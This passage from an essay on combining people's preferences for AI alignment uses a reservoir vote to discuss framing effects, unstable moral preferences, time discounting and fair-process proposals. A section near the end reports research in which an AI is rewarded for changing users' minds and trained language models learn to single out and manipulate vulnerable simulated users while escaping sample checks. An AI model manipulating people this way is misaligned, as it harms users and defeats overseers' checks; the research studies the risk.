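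Framing affects moral judgments more generally. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of half a standard deviation when different people saw each wording. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowers that figure.

Splitting one decision into two can also change the result. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices, which only 3% made, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so both the win and the loss are $10 better. When another group of 86 people saw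 the two combined gambles side by side, all of them chose the better one. An AI that carried out each separate answer would therefore give most people the combination that everyone in the second group rejected.

### The same question on another day

Training data for AI usually comes from asking each person each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested whether people give the same answers when asked again. Participants read descriptions of two imaginary patients and decided which should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 such pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

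When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from it roughly 10% to 18% of the time. The maximum is 50%, since the usual answer is whichever one the person gave more often. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to a repeated pair. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, because on controversial pairs people took longer over their unusual answers (about 11 to 14 seconds on average) than their usual ones (9 to 10 seconds), and they changed their minds most when the two patients were nearly tied by their own standards.

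The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, chose the same patient in about 80% of all possible pairs. Models of two different people agreed in about 74%. Models of an artificial participant who always followed the same rules agreed in only about 88%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. More than half of the apparent change within a person therefore comes from error in fitting the models.

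A larger study from November 2025, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. They changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. One model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it predicted every group's choices less accurately.

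Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random variation in people's answers. But noise alone would make a model equally wrong in every later session. For the least stable people, errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests, which suggests that their preferences were also drifting. The sessions spanned only two weeks, and the participants weren't doctors and had nothing at stake, so the studies provide little evidence about how a transplant committee's views would change over years.

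In a large group, independent noise partly cancels out. On the original ballots, Keep beats Spend by 55 to 45. If every resident had a 15% chance of giving the opposite answer, a poll would show a majority for Spend only about 13% of the time. But changes that many people share don't cancel out.

### A poll in summer and a poll in winter

Suppose the 45 residents who rank Spend first do so only in summer, when their gardens are dry. In winter they put Moderate first, Spend second and Keep last. Everyone else's ranking stays the same. The result then depends on both the date and the rule:

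| Rule | Summer poll | Winter poll |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Spend, with 45 first places | Moderate, with 70 |
| Instant runoff | Keep, by 55 to 45 over Spend | Moderate, with 70 first places |
| Head-to-head majorities | Moderate | Moderate |
| Borda count | Moderate | Moderate |

Moderate is the Condorcet winner in both seasons. It beats Keep 70–30 in each, and its lead over Spend grows from 55–45 in summer to 100–0 in winter. Plurality counts only first choices, and those change with the season.

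This is one reason to prefer rules that use whole rankings, but their results can still depend on when residents are asked. If the 45 residents put Keep first in winter, Keep would have 75 first places and would also win under head-to-head majorities. The AI would then have to decide which season's preferences to follow, even though the policy affects residents in both seasons.

### Consistent people, inconsistent group

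Preferences about when to receive something raise a further difficulty. A discount factor is the value someone places on a benefit one time step from now, as a fraction of its value today. Someone with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 values 10 units next month as much as 9 today.

The review that Baum cites reports discount rates from −6% to infinity, which correspond to annual discount factors from 1.06 down to 0. The estimates did not converge over about 25 years of research. One reason is that people's choices about delayed money also depend on factors such as expected inflation and trust that the money will arrive. In an experiment the review describes, 82% of people preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When both payments had a 50% chance of arriving, 39% preferred the earlier one.

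Suppose Rosa's monthly discount factor is 0.9 and Karl's is 0.5, and the AI averages the values they place on each option. It can release 1 unit of water now or 1.3 units a month later. Rosa would wait because she values the later release at 1.17, while Karl values it at only 0.65 and would rather have the water now. The average value of waiting is 0.91, which is less than the value of 1 they both place on releasing now, so the AI releases the water now.

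The AI's choice changes if both dates are moved ten months later. The average value of 1 unit in ten months is (0.9^10 + 0.5^10)/2, or about 0.175. The average value of 1.3 units in eleven months is about 0.204, so the AI plans to wait. But when the tenth month comes, it faces the original choice and releases the water at once.

Both neighbours are consistent. Rosa would always wait, however far off the options are, and Karl never would. The group's preference reverses because Karl gives almost no weight to anything ten months away, so Rosa's patience decides distant choices, while Karl's impatience counts fully in near ones.

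### Why the AI needs a memory

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how badly this can end. The example there concerns one agent's wishes for work and play, but the numbers also fit the reservoir. Each month the AI either releases water, which gives Karl 0.5 units of utility, or stores it, which gives Rosa 0.3. With the same discount factors as before, adding up their utilities gives these totals:

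| Plan | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always release | 1.00 |
| Always store | 3.00 |
| Release once, then always store | 3.20 |
| Release twice, then always store | 3.18 |

The best plan is to release once and store from then on. But a month later, the AI faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it again decides to release just once. It does this every month and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

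Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose an AI must meet Harsanyi's conditions, count everyone's preferences, and be dynamically consistent, meaning that what it prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer tomorrow. If people's discount factors may differ, then no reward that depends only on the current situation and action will work. Such rewards, called Markovian, are standard in reinforcement learning.

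By Harsanyi's theorem, the AI must value plans by a weighted sum of Rosa's and Karl's utilities, with fixed weights. Rosa multiplies future utility by 0.9 for each month of delay, while Karl multiplies it by 0.5. The AI has only one discount factor, which would have to equal both 0.9 and 0.5 to keep the weights fixed.

The solution is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. Each month the AI multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor, so it has to remember only one extra number per person. After the first release, Karl's weight is 0.5 and Rosa's is 0.9. Storing from then on is worth 2.70 and releasing once more is worth 2.68, so the AI stores, as it had planned.

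This makes the AI consistent, but not obviously fair. After ten months Rosa counts about 357 times as much as Karl. Karl hardly minded at the start because he gave the later months so little weight, but he may mind a lot when they arrive. The preferences people had in the first month bind everyone who comes later, including those people's own later selves. Pitis thinks people shouldn't have to keep carrying out their ancestors' preferences, and suggests "historical discounting", in which the AI gradually replaces the old weights with fresh ones. In a version of the work-and-play example where tastes change over the first ten steps, keeping 95% of the old weights at each step gives the first decision-maker 3.163 units out of a possible 3.200, and the AI still adapts to the new tastes.

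That tradeoff seems good, but only because the example favors it. Somebody has to choose the 95%, and Pitis also leaves open how to set the AI's discount factor. The problem would disappear if everyone had the same discount factor. A designer could impose one, but this would override people's stated preferences about time.

### Averaging over a person's selves

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) treats one person's changing preferences as a problem of group choice. It proposes that a person should act on their present beliefs about the facts and a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and possible future selves. The utilities are averaged because a self whose values get no weight has a complaint. Beliefs need no averaging because all the selves are trying to get at the same truth, and the present self can already take into account what the others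 believed.

This works naturally for the 45 residents whose preferences change with the seasons. Suppose that in summer they give Spend a utility of 1, Moderate 0.1 and Keep 0, as before, and in winter they give Moderate 1, Spend 0.5 and Keep 0. If both seasons count equally, their average utilities are 0.75 for Spend, 0.55 for Moderate and 0 for Keep. Adding the other 55 residents' utilities brings the totals to 52.75 for Moderate, 52.5 for Keep and 33.75 for Spend, so Moderate wins. But if summer counts for 51%, Keep wins.

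The residents' preferences do not determine that weight. The calculation also assumes that a unit of utility in July equals a unit in January, which raises the problem of comparing utility between people for one person at different times. The comparison gets harder over a lifetime. One of Pettigrew's characters wanted for years to be a musician and now wants to study physics. It is far from clear that her abandoned ambition should count at all, let alone in proportion to how long she had it.

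Averaging utilities and beliefs separately has another flaw, which Pettigrew illustrates with two friends, Maura and Noni, and a film that is either a biography or a political drama. Maura gives the biography 3 and the drama −5, and is 75% sure that it's the biography. Noni's utilities and beliefs are reversed. Each therefore expects 1 unit from going, compared with 0 for staying at home. But the average utility of each type of film is −1, so staying at home comes out better when utilities are averaged film by film. The answer depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Pettigrew accepts that averaging over selves can go wrong in the same way, but argues that the problem can be solved.

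### Counting only good choices, or leaving gaps

Another remedy is to count only the choices people make under good conditions, such as when they are rested, informed and unhurried. Keswani and colleagues want AI to follow changes in preference that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but the two are hard to tell apart. Some of their participants relied more and more on the feature of the patients that mattered most to them. They might have been getting tired or working out what they really thought, and their choices would look the same either way. The researchers conclude that AI developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

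Obvious ways of filtering out unreliable answers can also fail. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, answers that took at least nine seconds were no more stable than the rest. A designer could ask every question in two wordings and count only the people who answer both the same way, but for the disease problem that would exclude at least half of the students. As with idealised preferences, somebody has to decide what counts as good conditions for answering, and that choice can determine the result.

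The more modest remedy is to record only the comparisons that a person makes reliably and leave the others blank. The 45 residents always rank Spend and Moderate above Keep, but their order for Spend and Moderate depends on the season. If the AI leaves that comparison blank, Moderate still beats Keep by 70 to 30. It also has 55 votes against Spend, a majority however the 45 residents would have voted, so it remains the Condorcet winner and the AI doesn't need to know which season's order reflects what these residents really want.

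When gaps in people's preferences could change which option wins, the AI still needs a way to act, as it does with the comparisons that Eckersley would leave open. Gaps can also let a series of choices leave someone worse off. Suppose Rosa can't compare a green lawn with a healthy river, whether or not the lawn comes with a small rebate. An AI could move her from the lawn with the rebate to the river, and later from the river to the lawn without the rebate. Neither move goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something worse than what she started with. To avoid this, the AI must remember which options she has given up and never leave her with something worse than one of them.

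Even so, leaving gaps is probably the best place to start, because it requires the fewest invented numbers. The AI can save averaging for cases where the gaps matter and the changes are regular enough to predict, such as seasonal ones. For this to work, questionnaires have to offer "I can't compare these" as an answer. The kidney studies and Tversky's gambles forced people to choose, and so do many of the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots.

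### An AI that changes what people want

An AI that advises people, or decides what they experience, can itself change their preferences, and none of these remedies accounts for that. Suppose the reservoir AI earns a point for every resident who, at the end of the year, says that the year's policy was their first choice. If preferences stay as they are, its best score is 45, for Spend. If it also writes the community's newsletter, it could fill the newsletter with pictures of dying lawns to win over the 25 residents who prefer Moderate. Winning them over would raise its score to 70, although the reservoir would be no better managed. Training that rewards high scores would favour this behaviour even if nobody intended it.

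In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues model people whose preferences change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. They show that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI for influencing people in ways those people wouldn't want. They also compare eight definitions of what it means for an AI to serve someone whose preferences change. Each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use.

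A good definition is hard to find. If the AI serves whatever preferences people have at the end, it has an incentive to give them preferences that are easy to satisfy. Pettigrew raises the same objection to a theory of individual choice on which you should change your values whenever the new ones would be better satisfied. If the AI serves only the preferences people have at the start, it will resist any change those preferences don't favour, including changes that come from learning something or becoming a parent. If the AI needs the approval of all of a person's earlier and later selves, it may hardly be able to act.

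Shortening the AI's planning period can help, because an AI that optimizes only this week's score has little reason to spend months changing people's minds. Carroll and colleagues consider this only a partial solution. It also works better for a chatbot than for managing a reservoir, which requires planning years ahead.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a later paper by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, found that language models do learn to exploit such incentives. Models trained on approval from simulated users learned to manipulate the users who responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and treated the others properly, so an ordinary check on a sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Filtering out bad examples with a second model helped in some settings but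 led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment shows that training can reward manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how often real people would fall for it.

As a precaution, the reservoir's designers could score the AI on rankings collected before its newsletter goes out, or keep the newsletter from a randomly chosen group of residents and compare the two groups' rankings at the end of the year. A difference would show that the newsletter had changed people's minds, but the designers would still have to decide whether it had informed or manipulated them. They also couldn't use a comparison group to measure the effects of the water policy itself, because every resident lives with the same reservoir.

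## Whether combined preferences should be the target at all

If the reservoir AI's newsletter moves 25 residents to Spend, the count of preferences is the same whether the newsletter informed or frightened them. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing why the residents changed their minds, which a preference ordering doesn't record. Several critics conclude that no better aggregation rule will help, because the problem is in the rule's inputs.

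Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a preference ranking can come from a considered value, an addiction, social pressure or a passing fad, and looks the same in every case. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or giving in to pressure. Ignoring the choices people make while addicted would help, but any such filter depends on someone's view of what is good for people.

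Rankings also make reasoned disagreements look like differences of taste. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because they think open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because they think harmful speech threatens people's safety. The groups could debate these reasons, and one might persuade the other. A designer who records only the rankings can compare only how many people hold each.

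Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would also represent what people care about and why. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical.

Defenders of aggregation can reply that designers could collect people's reasons before their votes. Residents can debate before the poll, and people can vote on principles instead of outcomes, as the 1,002 Americans who wrote a constitution for a chatbot did. That seems right, but after the debate 45 residents may still want Spend and 30 may still want Keep, even though both sides understand each other's reasons. The designers would still need a way to decide how much water to release.

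### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. They would therefore have an AI treat preferences as evidence about those things, not as its ultimate target. *Justice After Identity* (2026) also treats preferences as evidence, and calls for some procedure to separate legitimate disagreement from preventable harm.

On this account, an AI should meet the standards of its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. A good assistant admits when it doesn't know what you want. It helps you think through hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It lets your values change without steering them, and it may refuse to hurt other people on your behalf.

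Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already relies on people judging replies against set criteria, although developers describe it as training on preferences. Annotators mostly judge which reply follows the instructions better or is less harmful. Someone who marks a reply as less harmful isn't reporting that they would enjoy it more.

The distinction affects how to combine the answers. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories. Weighting everyone equally makes sense for measuring how much people would enjoy the chatbot, but not for deciding whether it should generate those stories. For that decision, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might get a veto. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice some kind of discrimination, majority voting will produce a model that ignores it too. A developer could instead choose annotators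 from the people most affected by the harm, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept aggregation rules as procedures, but argue that designers should judge them by how well they serve some further standard. A defender of voting can agree and still think that giving each resident one vote is the most reliable way to serve the residents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument is much stronger against treating combined preferences as the final goal than against counting preferences.

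They also object on practical grounds to a single AI that pursues the combined preferences of all humanity. Like a central planner, it would have to work out the best plan for everyone, which would take an impossible amount of computation. Companies and governments have little incentive to build an impartial one, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. These are good reasons not to put one AI in charge of the world, but they hardly apply to an AI choosing among three policies for a reservoir.

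The standards should come from negotiation among the people affected, on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. If real negotiation is impractical, the AI could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. If the parties can't agree, each can run its own AI, provided it hardly affects anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that disagreement is more dangerous when a system can seriously harm others, but hope that people would at least agree on minimal safety standards. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

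All 100 residents would probably agree that a good reservoir manager keeps the dam safe, publishes honest measurements and sets aside water for the resident on home dialysis. But a good manager could choose either Spend or Keep, so this agreement doesn't settle the main dispute.

### The fair treatment of claims

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* argued that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, instead of trying to identify the true moral principles. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on joint work with Geoff Keeling, develops this idea against two popular views of what AI should aim for, that it should do what people intend and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless.

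Gabriel's first objection is that both targets give too little guidance to an AI that works in many domains and affects several parties. The instruction "be helpful" doesn't settle whether the reservoir AI should help the gardeners or the residents who want to save water. The second objection is that neither target adequately accounts for the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect, who may have very different beliefs about what is valuable.

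The alternative to combining preferences is to align AI with whatever principles result from a fair process. Gabriel thinks this produces a fuller set of principles, which can vary with the context, and reveals kinds of misalignment that other accounts leave out. For instance, an AI might do what its operator intends and still be misaligned because its principles exclude someone with a fair claim.

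A claim, in the philosopher John Broome's sense, is a reason to give someone something because it is owed to them, rather than because they want it. AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on his theory to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The resident on dialysis has a far stronger claim to water than a neighbour with a brown lawn, however badly the neighbour wants it. This avoids the mistake range normalisation made in scoring her death and his lawn equally. But somebody still has to judge how strong each claim is, and the residents may disagree about whether a farmer downstream has a stronger claim than a gardener.

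Defenders of aggregation can also say that a fair process among 100 people who still disagree will probably end in a vote. If so, an account based on fair process needs a voting rule too, but it adds the requirement that the majority be able to justify the result to the minority. A plan that sends all the water to 51 residents can win by 51 to 49, but the 51 would struggle to justify it to the other 49.

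### Fair processes with bad results

In the June workshop paper *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object to fair processes as well as to votes. If the people negotiating hold bad values, a process that treats them all fairly may produce norms that reflect those values. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. An AI that represented local opinion would support physical punishment wherever it was popular. Majorities have also often voted for discriminatory rules, so Kazeev and Phan separate the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces.

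One proposal is to set a fixed minimum standard for every AI. The AI's objective is to solve people's actual problems competently, and it must stay accurate, honest and lawful even when breaking these limits would get better results. For example, it may draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. Beyond this minimum, it should adapt to local values.

Kazeev and Phan choose these four standards because each has a benchmark other than public opinion, such as the facts for accuracy and outcomes for competence. They grant that caring about such benchmarks is itself part of a tradition, but say AI developers have already accepted it in practice.

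A floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness doesn't clearly exclude their own example of hitting children, which they note is still lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate AI would have to tell parents about the harm. But if a parent accepts the evidence and still asks how to do it, the AI's reason to refuse has to come from something other than those three requirements.

The floor also does not settle the reservoir dispute. It would stop the AI from lying about the water level, but Kazeev and Phan list growth versus conservation among the legitimate tradeoffs on which an AI should adapt to people's values. Spend versus Keep is such a tradeoff, so the residents would still need a way to choose.

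### Does democracy make an AI's rules legitimate?

If anyone knew the correct moral principles, they could justify building them into an AI by showing that they were correct. Since reasonable people disagree about morality, and even about whether it has correct answers, supporters of democratic alignment want the consent of those affected to provide the justification instead. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, test this idea against the alternative of relying on experts in ethics. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum who wrote about standing and measurement.)

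Some critics find the argument from better results incomplete. Condorcet's jury theorem could support a vote among experts just as well as a vote among everyone. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is in tension with the doubts that motivated the democratic approach.

They consider an argument from coercion more promising. If your AI assistant refuses to buy meat for you, the people who chose its rules may be restricting your freedom through it. To justify democratic alignment on this basis, its supporters have to establish four things:

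- An AI's rules really can coerce its users. This depends on whether users can easily go elsewhere. A supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce anyone if there is another shop nearby.
- The coercion would be unjustified. But "coercion is wrong unless justified" is a moral claim too, so supporters must explain why they are sure of it when they are unsure of so much else.
- A democratic process would justify it. The process needs rules, such as equal votes, which some people may reasonably reject. What everyone can agree on may also be too little to regulate an AI.
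- Experts could not solve the problem without a democratic process. They might do so by making sure that people can always choose among several AIs with different values, or by using a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone. They suggest combining the two, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

Their most practical remedy, letting people choose among several AIs, isn't available to residents who share one reservoir. A resident who dislikes the AI's policy still has to live with the water level it sets. The argument from coercion is therefore stronger for the reservoir than for a chatbot with many competitors, and so is the case for giving residents a say.

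MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises Schuster and Kilov's argument that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI can't make morally controversial outputs legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into an AI, and that either experts or the public can supply the values. This is only partly right about RLHF. Standard training combines people's comparisons roughly as a Borda count would, whoever supplies them, so RLHF also partly determines whose values prevail.

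### Several models, personal models and random draws

Developers can avoid some conflicts by not combining preferences into one objective. One method that Halpern and colleagues describe sorts annotators into groups, by demographics or by how they answer, and trains a separate reward model for each group. Another skips the groups and looks for a small set of reward models that together reproduce the population's disagreements. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, the models that prefer it should have about 70% of the total weight.

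A chatbot can then show several answers side by side or use the model that best matches the user. This resolves conflicts between groups that want different answers for themselves. Disagreements within each group remain. A developer who uses groups also has to decide how to define them.

Personal models can also account for differences within groups. Since nobody answers enough questions to train a whole model, developers can describe each person as a mixture of a few common reward models and estimate the mixture from a handful of answers. But personal models may show people only views they already hold, so some researchers want limits on personalisation. Because those limits apply to everyone, people with different views have to decide on them together.

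Separate models can partly work even for a shared reservoir. Suppose each of the 100 households receives 1% of the stored water, and a personal AI manages it as the household prefers. If the 45 who favour Spend use all of theirs, the 25 who favour Moderate use half and the 30 who favour Keep use none, the reservoir loses 57.5% of its water. This avoids disputes over whose garden gets watered, but any of the 30 who wanted a full reservoir for the sake of the river or later residents are left with one that is more than half empty. So separate models work only insofar as people care about their own share.

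Another option is random selection, in which a chatbot draws one model from the set each time it answers, so that over many conversations each view appears about as often as people hold it. This resolves the conflict over whose view should always win. Halpern and colleagues note that it also counters the tendency of trained models to repeat a few high-scoring answers.

Following the first choice of a randomly drawn resident each year works much less well for the reservoir, because a year of Spend leaves little water to keep the next year. A fixed rotation would remove the luck but not this problem. The resident on dialysis also needs guaranteed water rather than a fair chance of it, because if Spend would kill her, the first draw alone gives her a 45% chance of dying.

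*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes variety in an AI's outputs from shared authority over how to frame a problem, combine views and hear appeals. Most of these aggregation methods provide variety. In a dispute over a single reservoir, shared authority may matter more to the losing side. For example, if residents could add "repair the leaking pipes" to the ballot, they might find a plan that eases the original dispute.

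### Bargaining from a fallback

In bargaining, the setting for Nash's product rule, people look for a deal that everyone prefers to what happens if talks fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the view that an agreement may be fair if it leaves everyone better off than a fair starting position would.

If the dam stays shut when talks fail, the 30 residents who favour Keep already have what they want and can refuse every other policy. The 45 who favour Spend can do the same if Spend is the fallback.

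A random draw looks like a fairer fallback. Measured in the utilities that residents revealed through gambles, a draw is worth 0.475 to each of the 45 who favour Spend, 0.325 to each of the 30 who favour Keep, and 0.52 to each of the 25 who favour Moderate. But any of the three policies, or any other lottery among them, that would make one group better off than the draw would make another worse off. Bargaining helps people find and divide shared gains, so the residents have nothing to bargain over unless they bring in something else, such as an offer by the 45 to pay for other people's pipes.

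A wider range of options makes compromise easier. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider people who want an AI to pursue different rewards. They treat all the policies the AI could follow as points in a space. A policy ranks high for someone if that person prefers it to a large share of the space, measured by volume. This lets designers apply several ideas from voting theory, including the proportional veto core, which roughly lets any group rule out a share of the options equal to its share of the population.

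Suppose the reservoir AI can release any percentage of the water. Forty-five residents want it to release everything, 25 want half and 30 want nothing, and everyone likes a level less the further it is from their favourite. The 45 residents can veto every release below 45%, and the 30 residents can veto every release above 70%. Any level in between survives, even if groups combine their vetoes. The vetoes protect each side from the other's extreme, but the residents still have to choose a level between 45% and 70%. The range also depends on which levels the AI can choose. If it always had to release at least 20%, the 45 residents could veto everything below 56%.

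### Choosing principles directly

Instead of combining preferences, a designer could program the AI with a moral principle, such as maximising the welfare of all sentient beings. Baum argues that this raises many of the same questions, such as whether future generations count. If one person chooses the principle alone, only that person has standing. If the AI counts the pleasure and pain of other AIs, millions of AI copies could outweigh everyone else, just as copies with votes could win every election.

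The same reasoning applies to the other proposals. If the people affected by an AI are to agree on its standards, someone must decide whether farmers downstream count as affected, how to find out what those affected would accept, and what to do if one of them refuses. A fair process for weighing claims needs a list of claimants, and bargaining needs a list of parties and a fallback if they fail to agree. Under Kazeev and Phan's proposal, affected communities could challenge the floor, so someone must decide which communities are affected.

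A fixed rule against cutting off anyone's medical supply protects a resident on dialysis however her neighbours vote, while a ballot protects her only if enough of them care. But if the designer chooses a bad rule, the residents may be unable to vote to change it.
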